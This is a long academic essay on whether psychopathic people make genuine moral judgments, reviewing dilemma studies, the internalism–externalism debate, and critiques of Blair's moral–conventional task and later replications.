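For *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave ten moral dilemmas to 102 French university students, 91 of them women, who also filled in the Levenson questionnaire on psychopathic traits. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system can divert the fumes to a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether it was acceptable to divert the fumes and whether they would do it. Half of them answered the acceptability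 question first and half answered it second, but the order made no difference.

Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice the one person. For every ten extra points on the questionnaire, the odds of saying so rose by about a fifth. Their scores had no detectable relation to whether they called the sacrifice acceptable. The link with choice came from the items on callousness and manipulation, not those on impulsive and antisocial behaviour. For every ten extra points on the callousness and manipulation items, the odds rose by about half.

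The "know but don't care" view predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The result for choice was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and Tassy and colleagues did not test whether it differed from the result for judgment. Two results may not differ significantly even when one is significant and the other is not. The participants were also students, not psychopathic offenders.

A clearer result in the same study came from the half of the dilemmas in which the potential victim was a relative, such as a cousin working on the railway track. This cut the odds that students would choose the sacrifice by about two-thirds but barely changed whether they found it acceptable. People with ordinary feelings can therefore judge a sacrifice acceptable without choosing it, so a gap between judgment and choice is not in itself a sign of psychopathy.

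Tassy and colleagues thought that earlier studies of psychopathy might have disagreed because they worded the question differently. According to them, Cima and colleagues found no difference because they had asked whether an act was moral. But Cima and colleagues report that they asked their Dutch participants "Would you X?", and Tassy and colleagues would expect psychopathic people to answer that kind of question differently. The two studies therefore conflict, unless the Dutch sample was too small to show a difference.

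Saying yes to the sacrifice is not a sign of indifference to morality either, because a conscientious utilitarian would also say yes and would call it right. Calling the act unacceptable but saying one would do it anyway would be better evidence of indifference. Researchers could count how often each person gives that pair of answers and test whether it becomes more common as psychopathic traits increase. Tassy and colleagues analysed the two questions separately, so their results do not show whether it does.

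### The amoralist and Smith's reply

Even if better data showed that psychopathic offenders give ordinary verdicts about right and wrong without caring about them, philosophers would still disagree about whether those verdicts were moral judgments. In 1989 David Brink used the amoralist, who makes moral judgments but is indifferent to them, to argue for externalism. We can apparently imagine such a person without contradiction. If so, internalism is false, because it rules amoralists out. A real psychopath of this kind would strengthen the argument, since nobody could then object that we had merely imagined the case badly.

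Adina Roskies made a similar argument in 2003, based on patients with ventromedial damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these patients reason about moral questions much as other people do but often fail to act accordingly, and their skin does not show the usual response to emotionally charged stimuli. Roskies takes the missing response as evidence that they lack motivation. However, skin response is an indirect measure of motivation, and most of these patients had years of normal moral life before their injuries. Some internalists now say that a judgment can count as moral without motivating the person if suitably related judgments do motivate. If an aid worker still thinks after 20 years that she ought to help the poor but no longer feels like it, her belief would count as a moral judgment because of her earlier judgments. The same would be true of many of the patients,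 but not of someone who had been callous since early childhood. On another version, a belief counts as a moral judgment if beliefs of that kind motivate people in the community, so even a lifelong psychopath could make moral judgments if he lived among people who cared about morality.

Michael Smith defends a version of internalism that psychopathy threatens more directly. If a woman who protests outside abortion clinics is persuaded by an argument that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks internalism explains this easily, because the new judgment brings new motivation. An externalist has to add a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that a good person should care about other people's welfare itself, not only about being moral. Externalists reply that a good person can care about both. They can also explain the psychopath simply, as someone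 who lacks the standing desire.

Smith replies to Brink that amoralists try to make moral judgments but fail. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he compares them to a person blind from birth who has a device that lets her apply colour words as accurately as anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether she has mastered colour concepts or makes real colour judgments, and her accuracy does not settle the question. Smith argues that, similarly, using "wrong" accurately does not show that a person judges anything to be wrong.

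Smith's answer to the psychopath is part of a wider theory of moral judgment. *The Refined Moral Problem* sets out three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent: moral judgments are beliefs about objective facts; they motivate people, other things being equal; and nobody is motivated without a desire, which is separate from a belief. Externalists reject the second claim. Smith keeps all three by treating a judgment about what is right as a belief about what we would want if we were fully rational, so someone who makes the judgment and feels nothing is irrational. This requires that a person's most basic desires be open to rational criticism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says his earlier account of how they are was wrong, but he thinks a better one is available. Until he has one that works, he cannot be confident that a clear-headed and indifferent psychopath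 is making a mistake.

### Whether the dispute is only about a word

This argument can look like a dispute over a definition. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* describes a predictable exchange in which both sides imagine much the same person, who talks about morality without being moved by it. Internalists report that we hesitate to credit this person with moral judgments, and externalists report that we don't. Psychopathic people make few or no moral judgments if such judgments must motivate, but they make plenty if correctly labelling acts as wrong is enough. If the dispute is only about which definition to use, experiments with dilemmas could not settle it.

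In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich argues that internalists and externalists disagree about what it takes to understand a moral judgment. Both sides agree that people make a moral judgment only if they understand it. Externalists assume that applying the moral word correctly is enough for understanding, which internalists deny. Bromwich questions this assumption with an example from Tyler Burge about a man she calls Albert. Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he thinks they are works of art or religious objects, and that most of them would collapse if anybody sat on them. He applies the word correctly but misunderstands what a sofa is. So the amoralist's ability to apply "wrong" correctly does not refute internalism, though Bromwich does not claim that the example proves internalism.

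The example gives less support to the view that psychopathic people make no moral judgments at all. Albert surely believes there is a sofa in the hall, despite his odd ideas about what it is for. Similarly, a psychopathic man might believe that fraud is wrong but poorly understand what its wrongness consists in.

*The Externalist and the Amoralist* objects on behalf of internalists that if someone can believe an act is good and not care at all, it is mysterious how they differ from someone without the belief. A manipulative psychopath can use what he knows to predict who will be outraged, decide what to hide and make other people feel guilty, but he could do all of this just as well with beliefs about what other people call wrong. A better sign that he has moral opinions of his own would be disagreement with the people around him, as when someone in a slave-owning society concludes that slavery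 is wrong, because a person who only keeps track of what others call wrong has no reason to disagree with them.

In articles from 2015 and 2016, Victor Kumar tried to find a definition that favours neither side by treating moral judgment as a natural kind, a category that scientists discover rather than stipulate. People handled gold for thousands of years before chemists found out what it was, and they could be wrong about whether a given lump was gold. Kumar thinks psychologists have similarly discovered that when people make moral judgments, they tend to treat a norm as serious, as applying in other times and places, as independent of authority and as objective. Something can have only part of this cluster of features, as a penguin is a bird that cannot fly. Kumar concludes that psychopathic people's capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent, so they are not the counterexample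 to internalism that externalists wanted. He does not think this vindicates internalism, though, because internalism cannot explain their deficits.

Kumar's account is only partly neutral. He takes his four features from research on the moral–conventional task, so a flaw in the task would be a flaw in his criterion. His list also leaves out motivation, which usually accompanies moral judgment in ordinary people, and an internalist will ask why. But research could help to answer these questions. The proposal also suits a condition that comes in degrees, since it would be odd if moral judgment vanished when a man's PCL-R score went from 29 to 30.

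### Learning right from wrong without feeling

Anyone who holds that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care also has to explain how psychopaths acquired that knowledge. Blair proposes that ordinary children acquire it by coming to associate acts such as hitting with the victim's distress, but this can't explain how someone who barely responds to distress would acquire it.

The simplest way psychopaths could learn right from wrong without moral emotion is from what other people tell them. Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine comes from testimony, and Williamson argues in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* that people can acquire moral knowledge this way too. Children can also learn moral rules from examples, much as they learn grammar. If adults condemn hitting, biting and kicking but not a doctor's injection, an intelligent child can work out that hurting people is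 wrong unless there is a good reason, and apply this rule to cases nobody has mentioned.

Dos Santos (2018), in *Moral capacities*, adds an argument from cognitive empathy, the ability to identify and predict what others feel, which psychopathic people seem largely to have. He argues that this ability is enough for moral knowledge, even for someone who never shares the feelings. Cognitive empathy cannot provide that knowledge alone, because knowing that a remark will humiliate someone is only knowing a fact about her, which a bully also knows. But someone who has also learned that humiliating people is wrong can conclude, without feeling anything, that the remark would be wrong. It is therefore not obvious why someone who can tell what upsets people and why would need feeling to recognize moral reasons.

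Dos Santos's requirement for moral knowledge is harder to meet in this way. He says that a person must understand moral rules as a special class of reasons with their own weight, ranking above others. A psychopathic man can certainly learn that other people give moral rules this weight, but the two sides disagree about whether moral knowledge requires him to give them any weight himself.

Levy accepts that psychopathic people may learn to sort acts much as others do. He calls the result knowledge about morality, like that of the anthropologist in his example, and doubts that it is moral knowledge, which requires belief. He limits this doubt to wrongness that depends on causing distress. If some moral rules rest on something else, such as divine commands, a psychopathic person might know those rules.

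But people who rely on hearsay are not always in the anthropologist's position. A woman blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red, and her belief is about tomatoes, not about how people talk. If English speakers agreed tomorrow to call that colour "blue", she would not think the tomatoes had changed. If a grower told her about a variety that ripens to orange, she would change her mind about that variety. She has never seen red and cannot check a tomato's colour for herself. In the same way, a psychopathic man might know that fraud is wrong. But the blind woman trusts sighted people because she thinks they detect something she cannot. If he thinks moral talk is a superstition that is useful to him, he has learned only what people say. Some psychopathic people may be like the blind woman and others like the anthropologist.

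Philosophers who write about moral testimony also distinguish knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. Suppose a woman believes that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend told her so, but she does not know the reasons. Alison Hills holds that the woman may well know that it is wrong but does not understand why. If she did, she could explain why in her own words and work out what followed for eating fish or wearing leather. The woman may have normal feelings, so a person can lack moral understanding without lacking moral emotion.

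A psychopathic person might understand why an act is wrong without appreciating that it is wrong. A swindler with good cognitive empathy could explain that cheating a widow is wrong because she will lose her home and find it hard to trust anyone again. He could also see that cheating her sister would be wrong for the same reason. He would then meet Hills's conditions for understanding fairly well, and in this respect he is better placed than a blind woman, who cannot discover a tomato's colour unaided. But if the widow's loss counted for nothing when he decided what to do, he would still not appreciate that the fraud was wrong.

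A psychologist can more easily investigate whether he believes the fraud is wrong. In a version of the tomato question, the psychologist can ask him whether the fraud would still be wrong if no law or authority forbade it.

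## Whether psychopathic offenders can tell moral rules from conventions

Psychologists have asked offenders a simpler version of this question since the 1990s. They ask about events at school rather than fraud, and have the offender imagine that a teacher has given permission. An oddity in Blair's 1995 result makes it hard to interpret, and the largest study of prisoners since then did not find that psychopathy as a whole made a difference.

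### Eight stories and four questions

Blair's version of the moral–conventional task uses eight very short stories. Dolan and Fullam (2010) list them, along with the questions and the scoring, in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks another child over, smashes the school piano, or takes someone else's bag. In the four conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, or a child turns his back on the teacher. The psychologist reads each story aloud and then asks four questions about it.

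| Question | What it measures | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK to do this? | Permissibility | 1 point for each "no", so 0 to 4 for each kind of story |
| How bad was it, from 1 to 10? | Seriousness | Up to 40 for each kind of story |
| Why is it bad? | Reasons | Sorted into the victim's welfare ("It will hurt him") or social norms ("It's not acceptable") |
| If the teacher said anybody could do it, would it be OK? | Dependence on authority | 1 point for each "no", so 0 to 4 for each kind of story |

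The school's ordinary rules apply in the first three questions but are suspended in the last. Most people say at first that none of the eight acts is OK, because each breaks a rule. On the teacher question, someone who makes the usual distinction perfectly scores 4 for the moral stories and 0 for the conventional ones, a difference of 4. Someone who gives the same answer to all eight stories, whether "yes" or "no", has a difference of 0.

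Levy argues that the teacher's lack of power here is not peculiar to morality. Most words apply to things because of certain facts, and saying that a word applies does not change those facts. A teacher who says a piano is light does not make it easier to lift. Similarly, hitting is wrong at least partly because it hurts, and it hurts just as much when a teacher permits it. Someone who gave no weight to the other child's pain might therefore know that people call hitting wrong, but have trouble seeing why a teacher couldn't make it all right. We would expect this person to answer "yes" too often on the teacher question.

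### Strict answers from psychopathic patients

In his 1995 experiment, Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten non-psychopathic ones, all men in secure psychiatric hospitals. Sackris points out that Blair identified the psychopathic men from their files and left out four of the 20 PCL-R items. Their average score, adjusted for the missing items, was 31.6. Some may therefore have scored below 30, but Blair did not say how many.

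Blair expected men who had never learned from victims' distress to treat hitting as just another breach of the rules. The psychopathic men did fail to separate the two kinds of story, but they tended to say that none of the acts would be OK, whatever the teacher said, so they treated talking in class much as other people treat hitting. They were also less likely than the other men to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was bad.

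Blair thought the psychopathic men claimed to take every rule seriously because they wanted to show that they had reformed and so be released. The non-psychopathic men presumably wanted to be released too, yet they said trivial things were acceptable if the teacher allowed them. Blair's account can explain this difference if understanding the distinction between moral rules and conventions keeps people from exaggerating. A man who understands it will realise how strange it sounds to call talking in class wrong in all circumstances, while a man who doesn't can't tell which rules he should be strict about, so he is strict about all of them to be safe.

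But other kinds of men would give the same answers. One man might sincerely regard all eight acts as morally wrong. Levy mentions this reading, on which psychopathic people have too many moral rules, not too few. Another man might see the difference between hitting and talking as clearly as anyone but exaggerate more than the non-psychopathic men did. This would not be surprising, since Blair chose the group for its high scores on the PCL-R, which includes items for manipulation and pathological lying. Only a man who sees no difference and exaggerates has the deficit that Blair was looking for, and the yes-or-no answers don't distinguish him from the others.

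The reasons the men gave are better evidence for Blair. The psychopathic men talked about the victim less often, and a wish to impress the staff does not obviously explain this, since talking about the victim would help a patient seem reformed. But some patients may think the staff mostly want to hear about respect for rules. A man may also not mention that hitting hurts because it seems too obvious to say, and he was asked only why the act was bad.

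The groups were also very small. According to Sackris, only six of the ten psychopathic men did not make the distinction the way the comparison group did. Even if those ten men were a random sample of psychopathic offenders, six out of ten would fit a true failure rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With ten men in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology. Differences that reach statistical significance in such small groups tend to be overestimates, so even if the deficit is real, we should expect larger studies to find a smaller one.

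### Blair's own follow-up studies

Later in 1995, Blair, Jones, Clark and Smith repeated the experiment with adult offenders and also asked them about good deeds. The psychopathic men again had trouble separating moral from conventional breaches, but they judged the good deeds normally. This fits Blair's theory, because people do not learn that helping is good by seeing a victim in distress. It also makes boredom or confusion a less likely explanation, since either should have affected their judgments of good deeds too. The men may still have been trying to seem reformed, because that would also lead them to approve of good deeds.

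In 1997 Blair compared 16 children with high psychopathy scores to children with low scores. Under the ordinary school rules, the two groups gave similar answers about which acts were permissible and how serious they were. The high scorers distinguished less between moral and conventional stories only when asked about acts the teacher had allowed. Blair's explanation for the adults' strictness, that they hoped to be released, does not easily apply to children who are not locked up. But the high scorers mentioned victims' welfare as often as the low scorers did. In a larger study of children in 2001, Blair and colleagues found that high scorers mentioned it less, but only when the teacher had allowed the act.

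The finding about victims' welfare has therefore been inconsistent, while the difference on the teacher question has been more stable. Neither finding seems to suggest a complete inability to tell harm from a breach of custom, at least in the children, who distinguished the two kinds of story as well as anyone when the normal rules applied.

Commentators disagree about how to count these studies. Sackris overstates the case in writing that every attempt to replicate the original result has failed. The studies Sackris lists in support include one on how the skin responds to distressing pictures and the Dutch study of dilemmas by Cima and colleagues. Neither used the moral–conventional task, so neither counts as an attempt to replicate the result. The list also leaves out the second adult study of 1995, which repeated the main finding. Larsen says more cautiously that Blair did not fully replicate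 the result in either adults or children. Larsen also reports that by May 2019 Google Scholar recorded 1,723 citations of the original paper, but only 346 of the second adult study and 163 of the 1997 study of children. Many people who cite the original result may not know how much weaker it looks alongside the others.

### A forced choice for 109 prisoners

If the men in Blair's experiment were trying to look good, a better test would prevent them from being strict about everything. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) designed such a test. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that half were wrong regardless of any rule, and asked them to pick out that half. A man who wanted to seem law-abiding could not put every act in the same group, so his best strategy was to answer correctly. The researchers also tested a comparison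 group of healthy people who were not in prison.

The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. This null result, from 109 people, is stronger evidence than one from a group of 14 men. With 109 people, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.27, at which psychopathy would account for about 7% of the differences in performance. If the new format measures the same thing, the study would very probably have detected a deficit as large as the one Blair's small groups suggested, but it could easily have missed a slight one.

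Total scores can also hide differences between the parts of the checklist. Some facets did predict performance, and Levy reports that prisoners with higher scores on the affective facet did worse. Blair's theory predicts this, but makes no prediction about parasitic lifestyles or early arrests. Testing all four facets separately gives roughly a one in five chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent. But the finding deserves more weight than a surprising result for another facet would, because Blair would have picked the affective facet in advance.

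Intelligence mattered much more, explaining 54% of the variance in performance by Levy's account (a correlation of about 0.73). This is strange, because most three-year-olds can do what the test measures. Levy proposes that intelligent prisoners can work out how other people use moral language, while prisoners who can't do this must rely on their own judgment, which is impaired by weak emotions. That would explain both findings, but it is still a hypothesis, because a link between intelligence and performance doesn't show how the intelligent prisoners arrived at their answers.

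Aharoni and his colleagues concluded only that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopathic individuals cannot know what is morally wrong. Levy describes them as concluding that psychopaths' moral knowledge is intact, and objects that this is too quick. The objection is a good one against anyone who draws that stronger conclusion, but the summary of *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* does not go that far.

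### The same man in both tests

An invented example shows how much the two formats can differ. Suppose a prisoner named Martin takes Blair's version of the test. The psychologist asks whether each of the eight acts would be OK if the teacher allowed it, and Martin says each time that it would still be wrong. He scores 4 for the moral stories and 4 for the conventional ones. The difference is 0, so he shows no sign of distinguishing moral rules from conventions.

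A week later the psychologist reads Martin the same eight stories, tells him that four of the acts would be wrong even without a rule, and asks which four. He picks the hitting, the knocking over, the piano and the bag. He has sorted all eight stories correctly, so a researcher who saw only this result would say he understands the distinction perfectly.

Martin need not have changed his mind or learned anything between the two tests. Suppose he privately rates hitting 9 out of 10 for badness and talking in class 3, with the other acts in between and every moral violation rated above every conventional one. Suppose also that he tells prison staff that anything he rates above 2 is "always wrong". In the first test, he gives the same answer for every act because he rates them all above 2. In the second, that cutoff doesn't matter because he only has to pick the worst four. Answers in Blair's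 format depend on both how well a person can tell the acts apart and how readily he calls something wrong, while forced choice removes the effect of the second.

This solves the problem of the prisoner who is strict for show, but it also hides an important difference. Another prisoner, Neil, might rank the acts in the same order as Martin but think that anything is fine if the person in charge allows it. In Blair's version, he would say "yes" to all eight stories, including the one about hitting. Blair originally predicted this failure, and we might well worry about a man who answered this way. But in the forced-choice version, Neil picks the same four acts as Martin and also gets full marks. He may even be thinking only about punishment, since a school will usually punish a child more severely for smashing a piano than for talking.

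Telling people that exactly half of the acts belong in each group also helps them. Only 70 of the 256 ways to sort eight stories into two groups put four in each, so someone who guesses still gets half right on average, but the chance of a perfect score rises from 1 in 256 to 1 in 70. More seriously, people can use elimination. A prisoner who recognises the four conventional stories as matters of school etiquette can put the other four in the moral group without knowing what makes them moral. If he is unsure only about the piano and the skirt, he knows that one goes in each group, so he just has to decide which is worse. Levy compares this information to a scaffold for the prisoner's thinking.

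The format also means that a prisoner who keeps to the stated number and puts a moral act in the wrong group must misplace a conventional one as well. A single confusion in Martin's test would therefore give him two wrong answers and reduce his accuracy from 100% to 75%.

Researchers could avoid giving away the number by using the seriousness ratings from Blair's version. Four stories of each kind make 16 pairs of a moral act and a conventional one, and researchers can count the pairs in which a person rates the moral act as worse. Martin said "always wrong" to everything, but his private ratings would put the moral act higher in all 16 pairs. He would have to report those ratings honestly, though. If he gives every act 10 out of 10 to impress the staff, all 16 pairs are ties and the psychologist still can't tell whether he sees a difference, which is the problem forced choice was meant to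 solve. Giving both formats to the same prisoners, in both orders, would at least show how many of them are like Martin.

### The prisoner's own opinion and other people's

Levy's most important objection to forced choice is that it changes whose opinion the prisoner gives. Blair asked the men what they themselves thought. The forced-choice version has a right answer, and Levy thinks the prisoner has to work out what normal people would say is wrong regardless of the rules. A prisoner could do this without condemning anything himself, like the anthropologist in Levy's example.

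A prisoner who correctly predicts how others sort assault and bad manners sees some difference between the two, contrary to some descriptions of psychopaths. But he could predict correctly and still be indifferent to the difference. To find out whether he makes moral judgments of his own, researchers need to ask him for his own view and have some reason to believe his answer.

*What's wrong?* (2014), by Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, separated the moral views that offenders hold from the views they think society holds. This helps to compare theories of psychopathy, which predict different combinations. If psychopathic offenders never learned which acts other people condemn, they should do badly on questions about society. If they know the rules but reject them, as Levy expects, they should describe society's views accurately but disagree with them. If they judge as other people do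 but don't care, their answers to both kinds of question should be ordinary. Larsen counts the 2014 study, together with the 2012 one, among those showing that psychopathic people can make the moral–conventional distinction.

Researchers have since made the same comparison outside prison, using dilemmas instead of school stories. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study of American online workers with different levels of psychopathic traits. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits affect answers only because people misunderstand what society accepts, the traits should be related to the answers equally strongly in both groups. According to the review, the results suggest that misunderstanding and different personal standards both play a part. This does not fit neatly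 with the idea that psychopathic people know exactly what others think and simply reject it. But the participants were not psychopathic offenders, and each answered only one kind of question, so the study could not show whether any individual knew society's view and disagreed with it.

Asking prisoners both what they condemn and what society condemns doesn't guarantee honest answers either. A prisoner who wants to look reformed can work out what society condemns and claim to condemn it too. His two sets of answers will then match, as they would if he were sincere. A mismatch is more informative, because a prisoner has little to gain by admitting that he sees nothing wrong with something he knows others condemn.

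### Adolescents, and the shortage of later studies

Dolan and Fullam made the best-documented attempt to repeat Blair's procedure with young offenders, using his eight stories and four questions without forced choice. They tested 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure care or young offenders' institutions in north-west England. All had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent serious misbehaviour in young people. They scored the boys on the youth version of Hare's checklist and divided them into low (39), middle (31) and high (45) groups. The high group included everyone who scored above 24, so some members would not have met the usual North American cut-off for adults.

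Under the ordinary school rules, the three groups distinguished moral from conventional stories equally well. On the teacher question, the high group distinguished them less than the middle group did. This resembles Blair's 1997 result for children quite closely. But if the ability declines as psychopathy increases, the high group should differ most from the low group, and Dolan and Fullam highlight its difference from the middle group. The test also has only four stories of each kind, so changing one answer can shift a boy's score by a quarter of its range.

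Levy cites this study as evidence that adolescents with high scores know which acts are moral breaches but cannot reliably use independence from authority to identify them. The first claim seems right, but the second slightly overstates the result, because the high group still separated the stories, though less sharply.

The high group was more permissive than the low group about both kinds of act and rated conventional breaches as less serious, whereas Blair's psychopathic men had been too strict. Dolan and Fullam kept the boys' answers confidential from custodial and professional staff, so the boys had less reason to pretend they had reformed. This gives some support to Blair's suspicion that his patients were exaggerating. However, teenagers in custody may want to seem tough, and could say that hitting isn't serious whatever they really think.

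Replications since 2014 are scarce. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Sharlene Fernandes and Eyal Aharoni describe a study of juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits, apparently one that Cima and others published in 2017. The offenders correctly identified which acts broke moral rules and which only broke social ones, but they rated the moral breaches as less serious than other adolescents did. The comparison group had neither psychopathic traits nor a record of delinquency, so the difference might come from the traits or from the delinquency. Boys who have hurt people or stolen from them have a motive to think that such acts aren't so bad, even if their emotions are normal.

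These lower ratings are close to what Larsen would predict. Someone whose emotions were weak but not missing would still feel worse about hitting than about talking in class, and so would sort the stories correctly while finding them all less bad than other people do. If that is right, passing the moral–conventional task doesn't count against the theory that moral judgment depends on emotion, because the theory never implied that people with weak emotions would fail. Dolan and Fullam's results fit this explanation less well. The difference in seriousness they emphasise concerns conventional breaches, but a boy who was relatively unmoved by victims should differ from others mainly on the stories with victims.

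Other recent work with the task compares offenders with non-offenders. In *Cognitive processing of moral and social judgements*, Lahat, Gummerum and colleagues (2015) gave a computer version to 30 offenders, 30 students and 24 other participants. Such comparisons cannot settle whether Blair was right about psychopathic offenders, because most offenders are not psychopathic and any difference between the groups could reflect schooling, intelligence or life in prison.

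## Whether the moral–conventional task measures moral understanding

The offenders' results matter to philosophers only if passing the moral–conventional task is a sign of moral understanding. But Turiel devised the task to settle an argument about small children.

### Turiel's argument with Kohlberg

Turiel's teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, held that children between about two and a half and six think of wrong acts simply as acts that bring punishment, and learn to tell morality from custom only later. Turiel suspected that even young children treat the two differently. To show this, he borrowed a way of telling whether a child's judgment was moral or conventional from philosophy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, R. M. Hare had argued that moral judgments must be universalizable, which Turiel took to mean that they apply to everyone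 in similar circumstances. Alan Gewirth had argued that no institution can cancel a moral obligation. Turiel therefore asked children whether an act would still be wrong in another school or country, and whether it would be wrong if there were no rule against it. Researchers in this tradition also ask why an act is wrong and how serious it is, as Blair did, and expect people to condemn moral offences because of harm, injustice or rights.

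One five-year-old told Turiel that hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it, because it hurts others, but that a child could go naked on warm days if the rules let him. Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others found the same pattern in many studies of young children. Children develop this distinction gradually. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* followed children from two and a half to three and a half and found that the correlation between their judgments of moral and conventional offences fell from 0.78 to 0.30. At the younger age, a child who was strict about one kind of rule was usually strict about the other. This supports Kohlberg's view that the distinction develops, though it does so some years earlier than he thought.

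Turiel's argument only required him to show that young children answer differently about hitting and about wearing pyjamas to school. Using the task to diagnose a prisoner also requires assuming that the usual answers about hitting are what make a judgment moral. Philosophers had proposed many criteria for moral judgment without agreeing on any, and Turiel chose a few without trying to settle the disagreement. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris describes the result as a circle: Turiel took his criteria from philosophers and found what they had led him to expect, and philosophers then cited his findings as evidence that they had been right.

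The circularity would be harmless if the criteria reliably occurred together in clear cases of moral judgment and did not occur together elsewhere. Kumar's defence of moral judgment as a natural kind requires this pattern.

### Pinches, boxers and electrical sockets

Levy offers two everyday examples in which the task's criteria do not occur together. A pinch is wrong because it hurts someone, yet it is less serious than parking across a motorway entry ramp at rush hour. The rule against punching people is surely moral, but boxers waive it when they fight. A defender of the task could fairly reply that only the victim can give this kind of permission, and that in Blair's stories a teacher gives it. But not everyone would accept that outside authority is irrelevant to morality. Someone who believes that acts are wrong because God forbids them might say that hitting would be fine if God allowed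 it. We may disagree, but we would not conclude that this person has no grasp of morality.

Rules can also meet the criteria without being moral. Sackris points out that parents teach children never to touch an electrical socket, as an absolute rule that applies everywhere. A teacher's permission would not make it safe, and the rule exists to protect the child's welfare. But a child who breaks it is being reckless rather than immoral.

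If a 2002 finding holds up, children may pass the usual moral–conventional task partly because its moral offences, such as hitting, are more serious than its conventional ones, such as talking in class. In a conference paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional offences that children considered equally serious. The children no longer distinguished the two kinds, and tended to think the conventional rules were more obligatory.

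Other groups also "fail" the task as Blair's psychopathic patients did, by treating conventions as if they were moral. In 1987 Mordecai Nisan questioned children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, who gave mostly moral answers about every offence on the list, including mixed bathing and calling a teacher by his first name, yet nobody infers that these children are insensitive to distress. In 2014 Edward Royzman and colleagues found that American adults with low scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everybody had agreed to allow it. Royzman and colleagues think the question is hard because it requires imagining that a familiar rule does not exist. This difficulty might help explain why intelligence mattered so much in the forced-choice study of prisoners. It would explain Blair's result only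 if his psychopathic patients were also less reflective than the other patients, which is possible but unproven.

### Harm that an authority permits

None of these examples shows that people ever treat a harmful act as merely breaking a rule. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) looked for such cases in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Earlier researchers had nearly always asked about offences that a young child might commit, even when the participants were in custody for killing someone, as in Blair's study.

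Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adult volunteers online for a "Four Minute Morality Survey". Each volunteer read one of nine pairs of stories. After each story, the volunteer said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. In six of the pairs, an authority prohibited a harmful act in one story but not in the other. In one of these pairs, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and the school's principal forbid spanking in one story and allow it in the other.

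| Harmful act | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Each volunteer judged both versions, so the gap between the two columns is the minimum share of people who changed their answer. It ranges from 10% for hair-pulling to 49% for the commandos. But most people still condemned four of the six acts when no authority prohibited them.

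Two more pairs varied the time or place. About half the volunteers said it was OK for an officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, but only about a tenth said the same of an American ship in 2004. Eleven percent said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% said it was OK in the American South. Kelly and colleagues call both differences dramatic, but that seems too strong for slavery, which about nine in ten people condemned in either place.

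The last pair tested Nichols's idea that strong negative feeling makes people treat a rule as holding everywhere. It described mourners eating parts of their dead relatives, which 74% accepted in a foreign culture and 56% in northern California. This difference counts against Nichols's idea, but Kelly and colleagues assumed the story would upset people and did not measure whether it did. Since more than half the volunteers had no objection even in California, many may not have been very upset.

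### Replies on behalf of the task

Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes To Avoid In Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, objects that the sailor, the pupil and the prisoner are all being punished for something they did wrong. People may reasonably think that corporal punishment depends on authority in a way that hurting an innocent person does not, just as a judge may lock someone up but a neighbour may not. This explanation is convincing for the punishment cases, but it does not cover hitting and hair-pulling. Rosas notes that these two schoolyard offences produced similar results, so the adult subject matter cannot have made the difference.

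Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The morality of harm*, propose revising Turiel's hypothesis to say that people treat a harmful act as wrong regardless of authority, place or time if they see it as unjust or as a violation of someone's rights. They repeated part of the original experiment and asked people to explain their answers, which largely fitted the hypothesis. Fewer people changed their judgment between the modern and historical cases. In the whipping story, 16% condemned the modern case and accepted the historical one, compared with 41% in the original study.

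Stich, Fessler and Kelly suggest in *On the Morality of Harm* that this gap may be due to the replication's smaller samples. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because with about 200 people in the original group and 33 to 40 in the new one, chance would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. Their other objection is better. Some rights are local, such as a 15-year-old's right to hold a driving licence in New Zealand, so the new hypothesis must be about universal rights that no authority can remove. But anyone who thinks an act violates a right of that kind must, to be consistent, say that it would be wrong everywhere and whatever an authority said. So we learn from the hypothesis that people are consistent, but not much about harm.

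The wording of the questions matters too. Kelly and colleagues told volunteers that almost everyone 300 years ago thought whipping was appropriate, then asked whether it was "OK" for the officer to do it. Some people may have answered by the standards of the time. Sackris cites a 2021 study by Margoni and Surian in which people readily condemned an act in another time or place when asked for their personal judgment, but judged it more like a breach of convention when asked to assess it in that setting.

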